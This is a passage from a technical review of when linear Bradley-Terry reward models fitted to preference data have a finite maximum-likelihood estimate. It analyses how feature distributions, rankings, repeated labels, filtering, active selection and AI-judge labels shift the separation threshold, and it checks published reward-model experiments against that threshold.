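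- The one-dimensional margin condition: P(|u·x| ≤ t) ≤ ct for every t ≥ 1/γ. Close pairs must not be too common.
- The two-dimensional margin condition: for every unit vector v with u·v ≥ 0, P(|u·x| ≤ c/γ and |v·x| ≥ max(1/γ, |u − v|)/c) ≥ 1/(cγ). There must be enough close pairs, and they must differ in every other direction too.

The second condition is the unusual one. Most of the information about the weights comes from close pairs, where |u·x| is at most about 1/γ. Ruling out an error in a direction v requires close pairs whose score changes when the weights move along v. Features that are random signs, with the signal on only one of them, violate this condition because no pairs are close.

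A dataset can have plenty of close pairs and still violate the condition. Suppose two responses differ in whether they cite sources only when one is much better than the other. In each close pair, both responses cite sources or neither does, so the close pairs give no information about the weight on citations. In the pairs that do differ in citations, the verdict is nearly certain, and the fit can put a very large weight on citations without getting any of these pairs wrong.

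When all the conditions hold, a sample size of order γ·log⁴γ·(p + t) gives a finite fit with probability at least 1 − e^(−t). This matches the Gaussian requirement up to logarithmic factors, although the constant can be very large. The required sample size rises to order γ·log⁴γ·(p + γt) if the true preferences are not logistic in the features. Chardon and colleagues also showed that the two-dimensional condition is necessary, up to logarithmic factors, for the estimates to be as accurate as with Gaussian features.

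Every centered log-concave distribution satisfies the conditions in all directions and for all γ. A distribution is log-concave if its log-density is concave, as with the Gaussian, the Laplace and the uniform distribution on a convex body. The two-dimensional condition is harder to prove for random signs with equal weights. The proof randomly permutes the entries of x, which preserves their sum, and therefore the true reward difference, but changes the score in every other direction.

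This also explains why the random-sign example does not contradict universality. Random signs have independent entries and light tails, so they satisfy the first assumption of Montanari and colleagues. But the theorem also requires the largest true weight to tend to zero, which does not happen when all the signal is on one feature. The theorem does not cover the second example either, with equal weights and γ above √p, because γ grows with p.

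For the threshold to hold, the reward difference itself must be close to Gaussian. Spreading the true weights over many coordinates is enough to ensure this when the coordinates are independent, but not in general. A rotation of the features can spread one yes-or-no factor over every coordinate without changing which datasets are separable.

### Difference vectors of unequal length

Some response pairs are nearly identical and others have little in common, so difference vectors vary in length. Elliptical distributions are a standard model for this variation. Each vector is a random direction multiplied by an independent random length R, and possibly stretched by a fixed matrix. The Gaussian is a special case in which R hardly varies in high dimensions.

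In a model without an intercept, separation does not depend on the lengths of the difference vectors. If w·d ≥ 0, then w·(ad) ≥ 0 for every positive a, and likewise for strict inequalities. Rescaling each difference vector to any positive length therefore neither creates nor removes a separating direction. The lengths matter only because they affect the verdicts. A short difference vector usually means a small true reward difference, which makes the verdict nearly random.

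Rescaling turns elliptical features into Gaussian features whose signal strength varies from pair to pair. Pairs with the shortest vectors have near-random verdicts, which help prevent separation. Very unequal vector lengths should therefore raise the threshold for a given overall γ.

Tang and Ye (2019), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate*, simulated this with 1,000 observations and eight distributions of R, drawing 100 datasets at each setting. Their fits included an intercept, so rescaling can affect whether a finite fit exists. The impact should be small, because there was no true order effect and the intercept is only one more weight among hundreds. The table gives the ratio p/n at which half the datasets had a finite fit and the value from their theoretical formula.

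| Distribution of the length R | Simulated, γ = 1 | Simulated, γ = 9 | Formula, γ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, shape 4.5 | 0.435 | 0.110 | 0.128 |
| Pareto, shape 3.5 | 0.440 | 0.120 | 0.137 |
| Pareto, shape 2.5 | 0.455 | 0.165 | 0.172 |
| Gamma, shape 2 | 0.450 | 0.205 | 0.191 |
| Half-normal | 0.450 | 0.240 | 0.211 |
| Exponential | 0.450 | 0.260 | 0.246 |
| Gamma, shape 0.5 | 0.435 | 0.310 | 0.310 |
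| Log-normal | 0.380 | 0.355 | 0.450 |

The Gaussian threshold at γ = 9 is about 0.11. The Pareto distribution with shape 4.5 has few short vectors and gives nearly the same value. The gamma distribution with shape 0.5 has a great many short vectors, and its threshold is almost three times as high. At γ = 1, most verdicts are noisy regardless of vector length, and the distribution hardly affects the threshold except in the log-normal case.

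The formula is doubtful because it includes the length of each vector in the reward coordinate but treats the other coordinates as if their lengths were constant. Its value therefore changes under a rescaling that can't affect separation. Tang and Ye noticed a clear failure only for the log-normal distribution. They attribute this to the log-normal distribution not being determined by its moments, which breaks a condition of their theorem.

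The simulated values may not be exact either. In the log-normal case at γ = 1, with about 400 features, about 4% of the pairs have an individual signal strength above 1, and half are below about 0.05. The verdicts are therefore almost coin flips, for which the threshold is 0.5 whatever the features. The formula gives 0.497 here, which must be close to the truth, while the simulation gave 0.380. Numerical trouble with vectors of very different lengths could explain the gap. At γ = 9, evaluating h after rescaling also gives higher values than the simulations for some other distributions, including about 0.32 for exponential lengths and 0.40 for the gamma distribution with shape 0.5. The simulated values are still the safer choice for planning because they require more comparisons.

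Unequal lengths also affect classification error. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) models clusters of data as Gaussians with a random scale, which allows power-law tails. According to Mai and Liao, the classification error in that model depends on the whole distribution of the scale, so the mean and covariance alone don't determine it.

### One feature per item

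The threshold disappears in the original Bradley-Terry setting, where each of p items has its own strength and the features only identify the item. Ford's condition for a finite fit can be restated using a graph with an arrow from each winner to the item it beat. The MLE exists if and only if this graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can get from any item to any other by following arrows. An undefeated item has no arrow pointing to it, so the graph is not strongly connected.

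Suppose the pairs are chosen at random and every verdict is a coin flip. With n/p = 1/κ comparisons per item, each item loses 1/κ times on average, and the number of losses is approximately Poisson. The expected number of items that win at least once and never lose is then about

p·e^(−1/κ)·(1 − e^(−1/κ)).

For any fixed κ, this number grows in proportion to p. A large enough problem will therefore almost certainly contain an undefeated item, however many comparisons each item gets, so the threshold is zero. With 4,096 items and five comparisons per item, we should expect about 27 undefeated items and as many that never win. By contrast, Gaussian features with coin-flip verdicts need only two comparisons per weight for a finite fit.

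This is consistent with Cover's result for coin flips, which assumes vectors in general position. One-hot difference vectors are far from general position. For example, the vectors for X against Y, Y against Z, and Z against X sum to zero, whatever the number of items.

The number of comparisons per item has to grow like log p to get rid of undefeated items. Research on ranking has largely confirmed that this is also enough when the comparisons are well spread out. Simons and Yao studied tournaments in which every pair of items meets, and Han and coauthors extended the analysis to sparse random graphs. Fang and colleagues report that later work reached the best possible rate for accurate estimation on such graphs, with each pair meeting with probability of order (log p)/p, the density at which a random graph first becomes connected.

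*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) bounds the probability that no finite fit exists, for any pattern of comparisons. Let λ₂ be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix per comparison. If λ₂ ≥ 2·log(p)/n, that probability is at most 2/√p. λ₂ is small when few comparisons link one group of items to the rest, or when the linking comparisons have nearly certain outcomes.

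If every pair meets equally often and all items are equally strong, λ₂ equals 1/(2(p − 1)), and the condition becomes n ≥ 4(p − 1)·log p. For the 130 chatbots in the public arena mentioned earlier, that would be about 2,500 comparisons, which guarantees only that the failure probability is below 18%. The arena has far more comparisons but satisfies neither assumption.

A model can also combine item strengths with shared features. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, penalized the weights on the shared features but not the item strengths. Their proof that the fit exists still requires the comparisons to be well connected. Adding an indicator for each source model to an otherwise well-behaved embedding creates the same problem, because a source model that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite weight, even with hundreds of thousands of pairs.

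### Sparse features

Features that differ in only a few pairs cause a milder version of the problem. If the verdicts are coin flips, a feature that is nonzero in m difference vectors separates the data by itself with probability 2^(1−m), because all m verdicts have to favor the same sign.

With 1,000 such features, each differing in its own ten pairs, about two would separate the data on average, and the chance that at least one does is 86%. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, these features add only 0.01 to κ, so comparing κ with the Gaussian threshold would not reveal the problem. With 20 pairs per feature, the chance falls to 0.2%. Signal makes separation more likely because it makes the verdicts tend to agree. Word counts, topic labels and markers of rare errors can have this problem, and counting the wins and losses for each feature reveals the worst cases.

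### Language-model embeddings

Embedding coordinates are usually nonzero for every response, so rare features are mostly not a problem. However, the coordinates are not independent, and no theorem guarantees that they behave like Gaussian features. Based on the theory, most of the coordinates probably don't need to be Gaussian, as long as the reward difference is close to Gaussian.

This is plausible when annotators weigh many aspects of a response, such as accuracy, tone, detail and structure, but less so when one aspect decides most comparisons. For example, if exactly one response refuses to answer in many pairs, and annotators almost always prefer the other one, the reward difference will have separate peaks for these pairs. A histogram of score gaps from a penalized fit on held-out pairs would show these peaks. Each gap should be the first response's score minus the second's, with the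 order randomized, because gaps measured as preferred minus rejected are lopsided even for Gaussian features.

A team can also avoid assuming a distribution for its features. Once it has generated the responses, it can compute the actual feature differences and simulate the verdicts. It chooses a plausible reward direction, scales it to match the agreement rate in a small pilot study, and draws random verdicts. It then runs the linear program that tests for separation on samples of different sizes. The result depends on the assumed reward, but it accounts for unequal lengths, correlations and sparse features.

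### Pairs from a strong and a weak model

Developers often create preference pairs by pairing a response from a strong model with one from a weak model. If the order is random, the difference vectors form two clusters, one for each order. According to Mai and Liao, Pesce and coauthors found that two such clusters with equal covariance behave like a single Gaussian if the labels are unrelated to the cluster means. In preference data, the labels usually are related to the means because the strong model tends to win.

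In the extreme case, the strong model wins every comparison. Suppose the feature differences are Gaussian within each cluster, and let m be the distance from zero to each cluster's mean, measured in standard deviations along the direction that best distinguishes the two models. With the signs flipped, V is Gaussian with mean m and variance 1, and the formula for h gives the threshold.

| Distance m | Best direction identifies the strong model | Threshold | Pairs needed for 4,096 weights |
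|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 8,200 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.27 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.048 | 85,000 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.003 | 1.3 million |

The distance m depends on any difference between the models that the embedding captures, including differences annotators don't care about, such as formatting or favorite phrases. Two models with distinctive styles can therefore make the data separable even when their responses are close in quality, provided that the labels always favor the same model. The labels always do when a team marks the strong model's response as preferred without asking anyone. The normative-framework dataset described earlier comes close to this case because experts wrote most of its preferred answers.

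Some contradictory preferences are enough to reverse most of the drop in the threshold. If annotators prefer the weak model's response in a random 10% of pairs, the threshold at m = 3 rises from 0.003 to about 0.28. Filtering out close pairs lowers the threshold because it removes many of the comparisons that the weak model might have won.

A team can also include pairs in which both responses come from the same model. Suppose these make up half the pairs, their features have the same spread as the others', and their verdicts are coin flips. The threshold at m = 3 is then about 0.32, even if the strong model wins all the other pairs. With 4,096 weights, the number of pairs needed falls from 1.3 million to about 13,000.

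## Comparisons that are not independent

The threshold formula assumes that comparisons are independent, each with new responses and a verdict that doesn't depend on the others. Preference datasets often violate this assumption. For example, one annotator may rank several responses to the same prompt, two annotators may label the same pair, or a team may choose its next pairs after looking at earlier verdicts. The data still have a finite fit exactly when they overlap, and the linear program still tests for this. But p/n, with n the number of rows in the file, can be a badly wrong predictor of whether a finite fit exists.

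### Rankings

When an annotator ranks K responses to a prompt, the dataset gains K(K−1)/2 pairs, but only the K−1 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking are separate constraints. If a weight vector scores the first response above the second and the second above the third, it also scores the first above the third.

Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counted the rankings that a linear score can produce. In the paper's example, an art judge ranks paintings by a weighted average of their numerical attributes. Let Q(K, p) be the number of possible rankings of K paintings with p attributes. Another painting adds K planes to the space of weights, one for each old painting that it could tie with. Each plane cuts through Q(K, p−1) of the old regions, so

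Q(K+1, p) = Q(K, p) + K·Q(K, p−1).

With four paintings and two attributes, 12 of the 24 rankings are possible. The number is the same for any four points in general position, but which rankings are possible depends on where the points lie. For example, if one painting lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no weighting can rank it first or last.

The probability that some linear score reproduces a random ranking equals the probability of at most p−1 tails in K−2 coin tosses, where the coins land heads with probabilities 1/3, 1/4, …, 1/K. The average number of tails is K − H_K − 1/2, where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. A linear score can therefore usually reproduce a single random ranking once p reaches about K − H_K.

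The same number gives the threshold for a whole dataset. Suppose annotators randomly rank K responses to each of M prompts, and the features of the responses are independent Gaussians. As the weights vary, the vector of all MK scores ranges over a randomly oriented subspace of dimension p. The weights reproduce the rankings if the scores for each prompt lie in the ordering cone s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_K, where the responses are numbered from best to worst.

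Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013), in *Living on the edge*, showed that the ordering cone has statistical dimension H_K. Statistical dimensions add up when cones combine into a product, so the M prompts together give M·H_K. By the kinematic formula, the random subspace meets the product cone when p + M·H_K exceeds MK. Separation therefore sets in at

p/M = K − H_K.

The cone also contains vectors in which all responses to each prompt tie, and these don't separate any of the comparisons. The subspace contains no such vector except zero as long as p is below M(K−1), which is true at the threshold.

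Kabluchko, Vysotsky and Zaporozhets (2015) give one explanation for H_K in *Convex hulls of random walks, hyperplane arrangements, and Weyl chambers*. The k-th intrinsic volume of the ordering cone is the probability that a sequence of K random numbers sets exactly k records. The i-th number is a record with probability 1/i, so the average number of records is H_K.

| Responses per prompt K | Pairs per prompt | Weights per prompt at the threshold | Weights per pair | Independent pairs with the same effect | Prompts needed for 4,096 weights |
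|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 8,192 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.17 | 0.39 | 2.3 | 3,511 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 3.8 | 2,137 |
| 6 | 15 | 3.55 | 0.24 | 7.1 | 1,154 |
| 9 | 36 | 6.17 | 0.17 | 12.3 | 664 |

When n counts every pair from a set of rankings, p/n therefore understates the chance of separation. For example, 400 random rankings of nine responses produce 14,400 pairs. With 4,096 weights, p/n is 0.28, far below the coin-flip threshold of 0.5. But a finite fit to these rankings is likely only up to about 2,470 weights, so the data are almost certainly separable.

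Counting K−1 pairs per ranking gives too low a number. A ranking of nine is equivalent to 12.3 independent pairs, not eight, because neighbouring comparisons share a response. If random weights put the first response above the second, the second probably has a low score, so the chance that it also beats the third is 1/3 rather than 1/2. Sharing the winner has the opposite effect. If an annotator only names the best of three responses, the two resulting pairs support 0.83 weights, fewer than two independent pairs would, because random weights that agree with one of the comparisons agree with the other with probability 2/3.

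The probability of separation rises sharply at the threshold. With 664 rankings of nine responses, the records formula gives about 1% for 4,030 weights and 99% for 4,170.

If the rankings are random, the features don't need to be Gaussian. Kabluchko and colleagues use the fact that every subspace in general position meets the same number of ordering cones, and *Convex hulls of random walks* (2016) gives the count for any collection of planes through the origin. Applying this count to the planes of all M prompts together gives the same threshold for any features in general position, as with coin-flip verdicts on single pairs.

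Real rankings follow the annotators' preferences, which lowers the threshold below K − H_K, just as it does for single pairs.

### Repeated and contradictory labels

If two annotators give opposite verdicts on the same pair, a separating direction w must satisfy both w·d ≥ 0 and w·d ≤ 0, so w·d = 0. This removes one dimension from the space of possible separating directions but doesn't rule out separation.

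If each of N distinct pairs gets two coin-flip labels, about N/2 pairs get opposite labels, which leaves p − N/2 dimensions. The other N/2 pairs act like single pairs with random labels, so they are separable if more than N/4 dimensions remain. Separation therefore requires p > 3N/4, which agrees with Koriyama and Bellec's formula. Treating the 2N labels as independent comparisons would predict p > N. With m labels per pair, the threshold is (1 − 2^(−m))·N, which never exceeds N for any m.

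Repeated labels thus make separation more likely than you would expect from p/n when n counts labels, and less likely when n counts distinct pairs. The chance of separation also depends heavily on how the team handles the repeated labels. The table compares three treatments of N pairs with two labels each, both for coin-flip labels and for labels with the signal strength estimated from InstructGPT's labelers.

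| Treatment | Threshold p/N, coin flips | Threshold p/N, γ = 2.4 | Pairs to label for 4,096 weights, γ = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on both labels | 0.75 | 0.48 | 8,600 |
| Keep one label at random | 0.50 | 0.31 | 13,000 |
| Drop pairs with opposite labels | 0.25 | 0.11 | 37,000 |

In both columns, a second label on each pair adds about half as much to the threshold as a label on a new pair.

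Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) write in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that each comparison in practice usually has at most one labeler. When there are more, they propose replacing the labels with their majority vote, so that the reward model satisfies several axioms of voting theory. However, this lowers the threshold for a finite fit. With three coin-flip labels per pair, a finite fit exists up to p = 7N/8, but their majority is a single coin flip, which reduces the threshold to N/2. Soft labels, which record the share of votes for each response, avoid this reduction.

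Suppose the team instead slightly rewrites one response in each pair before collecting the second label. The 2N difference vectors are then in general position, so Cover's formula for coin-flip labels gives a threshold of p = N rather than 3N/4. When p is between 3N/4 and N, these near-repeats have a finite fit but exact repeats do not. That fit is of little use, though, because its weights grow without limit as the edits get smaller.

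### Filtering out close pairs

The last row of the table shows a common form of quality control, dropping disputed pairs, which reduces the share of verdicts against the true reward from 19.5% to about 8%. But those verdicts were preventing separation, so a finite fit now requires labelling 37,000 pairs, of which about 27,000 remain after filtering. Without filtering, 13,000 pairs with a single label would have been enough.

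A team can also use an existing reward model to keep only pairs in which one response is clearly better. Suppose the model is accurate and the team keeps pairs whose true rewards differ by more than 3 in log-odds. At γ = 2.4, about 21% of pairs remain, and only 2% of their labels are wrong. Evaluating the formula for h on the remaining pairs gives a threshold of about 0.09. A finite fit for 4,096 weights then requires about 48,000 remaining pairs, or 225,000 before filtering.

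Both filters make separation more likely than you would expect from p/n, even if n counts only the pairs that remain. Filtering can still be worthwhile. Pukdee and colleagues find that a reward function is easier to learn when it separates the compared responses by a large margin. A team that needs the ranking but not calibrated probabilities may therefore accept a dataset with no finite fit and control the weights another way.

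### Choosing pairs actively

In active selection, the team uses the labels it already has to decide which pair to ask about next. The obvious choice is a pair on which the current model is undecided. Choosing such pairs can make separation more likely, even though annotators often contradict the true reward on them.

Suppose the data so far are completely separable. The weights that rank every pair correctly form a cone. If the team chooses a new pair on which some of these weights favour the first response and others favour the second, some of them will agree with the annotator's verdict either way, so the data stay separable. A team that always chooses such pairs never reaches a finite fit, even if the annotators choose at random. When the current weights lie inside the cone, any pair whose two responses they score exactly equally is such a pair.

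A finite pool of candidate pairs eventually runs out of such questions. The pool's planes divide the weight space into regions, and each question splits the remaining regions into two groups. If the verdicts are coin flips, the average number of questions can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of regions. With 4,096 weights and a pool of one million pairs, that limit is about 38,400. If the team picked pairs at random, the data would stop being separable after about 8,200 comparisons.

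The same kind of count shows how few answers can determine a complete ranking. According to *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011), n objects in d dimensions have n^(2d)/(2^d·d!) possible rankings, up to a constant factor. For 1,000 responses in ten dimensions, this is about 2^168, compared with 2^8,529 unrestricted rankings. In principle, about 170 well-chosen answers from a consistent annotator could determine the order of all 499,500 pairs. Adding the implied pairs to the file would multiply the number of comparisons by almost 3,000 without adding a constraint.

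Selecting close pairs makes separation more likely when the team picks them to split the weight vectors that still fit the data, but less likely when the choice does not depend on the training labels. Suppose the team uses a separate reward model to pick pairs with a true difference below 1 in log-odds, which make up about a third of all pairs at γ = 2.4. Their labels are close to coin flips, and the threshold rises from 0.31 to about 0.48. The team then needs about 8,600 labels instead of 13,000 for 4,096 weights.

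Most real selection rules probably fall between these cases. A team that labels in large batches cannot split the cone with every pair, because it chooses the whole batch before seeing any of the labels. Many pairs in a batch will also be close in true reward, and their noisy labels can contradict one another.

### Pairs from a changing policy

In iterated RLHF, a team keeps collecting comparisons between responses from the language model (the policy) as training changes it. The features of later pairs in this on-policy data therefore depend on earlier verdicts. The likelihood has the same form as before, but the number of new pairs is a poor guide to whether they can prevent separation.

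Suppose that in the first round, a response with a list of sources always beat one without. The weight on sources then has no finite estimate. The policy learns to list sources every time, so in the second round both responses in each pair have them and the corresponding entry of d is zero. Adding more of these pairs doesn't remove the first round's separation. Only pairs in which one response lists sources and the other doesn't can do that. The data are therefore more likely to be separable than one would predict from p/n.

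Training can also produce the contradictory comparisons that were missing. If the policy starts to add long lists of irrelevant sources, annotators may begin to prefer responses with fewer sources. These verdicts contradict the earlier ones and can make the fitted weight finite.

The chance of separation also depends on which responses are compared. Two responses from the same improved policy are often close in quality. If the spread of true differences falls by half, from γ = 2.4 to 1.2, the threshold for those pairs rises from 0.31 to 0.42 and separation becomes less likely. If the team instead compares the new policy with the old one, the new one may win almost every time, which makes separation more likely, as with any pairing of a strong and a weak model.

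### Annotators with different preferences

Annotators who weight features differently add noise to the data for a single reward model. If each annotator judges only a few pairs, the personal part of their preferences lowers the effective signal strength, just as missing features do, so separation is less likely than a single annotator's preferences would suggest.

In an extreme case, the annotators form two equal groups. Each group decides every comparison by its own linear reward, without random errors, and the two rewards are uncorrelated across pairs. Each group's labels alone are separable at any sample size. But if a random annotator judges each pair, the best single linear reward gets 25% of the verdicts wrong, because it is always right when the groups agree but only half the time when they disagree.

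We let the separating direction use a multiple of both rewards in the formula for h, which gives a threshold of about 0.37. A model with 4,096 weights therefore needs about 11,000 comparisons to have a finite fit. Two random annotators agree 75% of the time here. Under the Gaussian model, that agreement rate would imply a threshold of 0.29, or 14,000 comparisons. The threshold is higher here because some contradictions fall on pairs with wide score gaps, as they do with a single yes-or-no feature.

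This finite fit depends on the groups sharing one set of weights. If the team gives each group its own weights to capture the difference, the model separates both halves of the data and no longer has a finite fit.

### Intransitive preferences

A population can have cyclic preferences even if every member has a consistent ranking. Xiao and colleagues give the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. One third of people rank three responses as A, B, C, another third as B, C, A, and the rest as C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

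If the three verdicts in the data form such a cycle, the difference vectors sum to zero, so a separating direction must give all three pairs a score gap of zero. A cycle removes two dimensions, compared with an average of 1.17 for a consistent ranking of three responses.

To compare the cases, we suppose that annotators judge all three pairs for each of M prompts and that the features carry no information about their preferences.

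- If one annotator ranks the three responses, cycles are impossible and the threshold is 0.39 weights per pair.
- If each verdict is a separate coin flip, a quarter of the prompts produce a cycle and the threshold is 0.46.
- If a random member of the Condorcet population judges each pair, a third of the prompts produce a cycle and the threshold is 0.48.
- If a majority vote of that population decides each pair, every prompt produces a cycle. All score gaps must then be zero, so the data are never separable.

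Cycles therefore make separation less likely than it is with rankings. The first three thresholds are below the 0.5 for unrelated pairs because three pairs among the same three responses contain overlapping information. In a file with only two responses per prompt, the verdicts can't form a cycle, and intransitive preferences appear only as noise.

### A consistent AI judge

A language model that applies a fixed rule labels a given pair the same way every time, so repeated labels add rows to the dataset but no new constraints. If the rule is linear in the reward model's features, the data are separable however small p/n is, as with ArmoRM's labels.

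Occasional random errors change this quickly. Suppose the judge applies a linear rule to Gaussian features, but some fault in processing its answers reverses each label with probability q, regardless of how close the pair is. The formula for h then becomes

h = min over a ≥ 0 of q(1 + a²) + (1 − 2q)·[(1 + a²)·arccot(a) − a]/π.

| Share of labels reversed | Threshold | Pairs needed for 4,096 weights |
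|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07 | 60,000 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 27,000 |
| 5% | 0.26 | 16,000 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 12,000 |

These errors prevent separation far more effectively than ordinary human disagreement, because a processing fault can affect any pair, however large its reward gap. Annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model must contradict the true reward on about 16% of pairs to produce a threshold near 0.27.

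The reversals also make the linear model misspecified, since no logistic curve levels off at an error rate of 1%. Chardon and colleagues cover such cases by defining the true weights as those that minimize the expected logistic loss. B is again the larger of e and the length of the true weight vector. The required sample size then rises from order B(p + t) to order B(p + Bt), up to logarithmic factors. They also give an example with Gaussian features where the extra factor of B is necessary.

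Random reversals show where the factor can come from. When each label is reversed with small probability q, the best weights have length B ≈ 0.9/√q, so q ≈ 0.8/B². In a well-specified model, the share of verdicts against the true reward falls more slowly, like 1/B. The probability that none of the n labels is reversed is about e^(−0.8n/B²), and in that case the judge's own rule separates them. Getting this probability below e^(−t) takes a sample of order B²t.

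With thousands of features, p is much larger than Bt and the extra factor hardly matters, but it does matter for a small model. With ten hand-made features, 1,000 pairs and a reversal rate of 0.1%, the chance of no reversal is 37%, so the data are separable at least that often, even though p/n is only 0.01.

A judge can label a given pair the same way every time but use a rule that isn't linear in the features. Suppose a linear function explains 90% of the variance in the judge's score differences and the rest is independent of the features. The best linear rule then gets about 10% of the labels wrong. For Gaussian score differences, the threshold ratio of weights to pairs is about 0.17, so a model with 4,096 weights needs about 24,000 pairs for a finite fit. The unexplained variance acts like label noise in the linear model, so separation is less likely than the judge's perfect consistency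 would suggest.

Bounds based on the error rate of the best linear rule apply whether the errors come from chance or from a mismatch. Kuchelmeister's bound for Gaussian features requires the labels to depend on the features through a single linear score, but the dependence need not be logistic. Under this bound, with 4,096 weights and a 10% error rate, about 121,000 pairs guarantee a finite fit with 99% probability. Kuchelmeister also reports a result by Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser that holds for any independent pairs, whatever their features and labels. With p weights and n pairs, if every linear rule has an error rate of at least 3p/n, the probability of separation is below 2^(−p). With 4,096 weights and a 10% error rate, this condition requires about 123,000 pairs. Both numbers are several times the 24,000 from the threshold formula because the bounds assume so little about the judge.

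The probabilities from a finite fit don't measure the judge's certainty. Pukdee and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to data that violate it gives the closest model in the family. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between true and fitted preference probabilities, averaged over the pairs the team chose to compare. For a consistent judge, the true probabilities are all 0 or 1, so a fitted probability of 80% reflects only how often the linear score mispredicts the judge on similar pairs.

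Labels can be just as deterministic without a judge, as when a team pairs responses from a good model and a bad one and always marks the good model's response as preferred. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these labels satisfy the Bradley-Terry model exactly if the two responses are independent given the prompt. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of its probability under the good model divided by its probability under the bad one. Contradictory labels arise only where both models produce similar responses, so a finite fit requires more pairs when the models differ more.

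## Evidence from fitted reward models

Nobody appears to have published a test of the existence threshold on real preference data. Many papers fit linear or nearly linear reward models, but they usually report accuracy only on held-out pairs and do not include the linear program that tests for separation. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it is consistent with the data being on either side of the threshold.

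### What a single fit can prove

A single fitted weight vector can sometimes show whether the data are separable. If it ranks every training pair correctly, the data are completely separable, however the optimizer found the vector. If it is finite and the gradient of the unpenalized log-likelihood is exactly zero there, the data overlap. A zero gradient means that Σ σ(−w·dᵢ)dᵢ = 0, where every σ(−w·dᵢ) is positive. A separating direction would have a non-negative dot product with every dᵢ and a positive dot product with at least one, so its dot product with the sum would be positive.

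A training accuracy below 100% does not prove that a finite fit exists. The data may still be separable if the optimizer stopped early or a penalty kept the weights too small to fit the hardest pairs. Quasi-complete separation can also occur at almost any training accuracy, because one rare feature can cause it even when the model gets thousands of other pairs wrong.

Training accuracy well below 100% after a long run without a penalty is good evidence against complete separation. According to the equations of Sur and Candès, when κ = 0.2 and γ = √5, where a finite fit exists, the fitted model ranks about 86% of its training pairs correctly, compared with 100% just past the threshold.

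### Linear heads on frozen features

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) contains the closest published match to the linear Bradley-Terry model. Kirin fitted a logistic regression without an intercept to 32,000 difference vectors from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. The features were hidden states of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that runs the same layers four times for each token. The fit ranked 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs correctly with the 2,048 features from the last run, and 60.6% with all 8,192 features from the four runs.

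These fits have κ = 0.064 and 0.256. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) cites about 63% agreement between annotators on HH-RLHF, which corresponds to γ ≈ 1.35 and a threshold of about 0.40. Kirin's held-out accuracy implies a linear signal of at least γ ≈ 0.6, for which the threshold is about 0.47. Both values of κ are below these thresholds, so under the Gaussian model both sets of features should have a finite fit.

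Kirin's results cannot confirm this. Both fits include a penalty on the squared length of the weights, which guarantees a finite optimum even for separable data, and Kirin does not report their training accuracy. A reviewer of an earlier draft found that three of the four probe fits had stopped at an iteration limit, so their results depended on the number of CPU threads. Those fits stopped before reaching their optimum, which does not show that the data were separable.

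*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation* found similar accuracies for linear probes on several model families, about 58–62% on HH-RLHF and 75–80% on Nectar, another preference dataset. It argues that the HH-RLHF probes are close to the limit set by annotator noise, because annotators agree with each other 63% of the time. That inference fails because two noisy annotators agree with each other less often than either agrees with the true reward. Under the Gaussian model, a perfect reward model would predict about 72% of verdicts at that agreement rate. Without the Gaussian assumption, the limit lies between 63% and 75.5%, and it is 63% only if annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. Kirin's small nonlinear networks also exceeded 63%, reaching about 65% on HH-RLHF. The low accuracy of linear probes therefore probably reflects missing features and estimation error as well as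 noise.

The linear heads that Yao and colleagues trained, with κ of 2.56 and 0.64, lie on the other side of the threshold. Adding an ℓ₁ penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, improved test accuracy by at least 3 percentage points over the baseline. Separation might explain part of that gain, but a penalty also reduces estimation error when a finite fit exists, so we can't tell from the gain which side of the threshold the data are on.

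Yao and colleagues' baseline would not have diverged visibly in any case. They list a batch size of 16 and a single epoch (one pass through the data), which gives only 50 updates for 800 pairs and 200 for 3,200. They also list a weight decay of 0.1, which keeps the weights finite by itself. A developer could use the same settings on completely separable data without noticing anything unusual.

Sun and colleagues nearly tested the threshold, though that was not their aim. They ran more than 12,000 experiments on frozen 2,048-dimensional embeddings from Gemma-2B, with training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. A stronger reward model supplied the labels, with simulated errors on 5% to 38% of pairs. With 5,000 comparisons, a linear head has κ = 0.41. The Gaussian threshold is about 0.47 for the noisiest labels and about 0.09 for the cleanest, so a finite fit should exist for the noisiest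 data but not for the cleanest. With 40,000 comparisons, κ is 0.05 and a finite fit should exist for both. The thresholds would be somewhat higher if the stronger model's reward is not linear in the embeddings.

Sun and colleagues used three-layer networks as heads and did not report training accuracy. They scored each reward model by how much results improved when it picked the best of 500 responses. This score depends only on the ranking, so it cannot detect weights that are too large. Their Bradley-Terry models outperformed ordinary classifiers when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Separation is more likely with clean labels, so if any of these fits were diverging, the divergence did not spoil the ranking.

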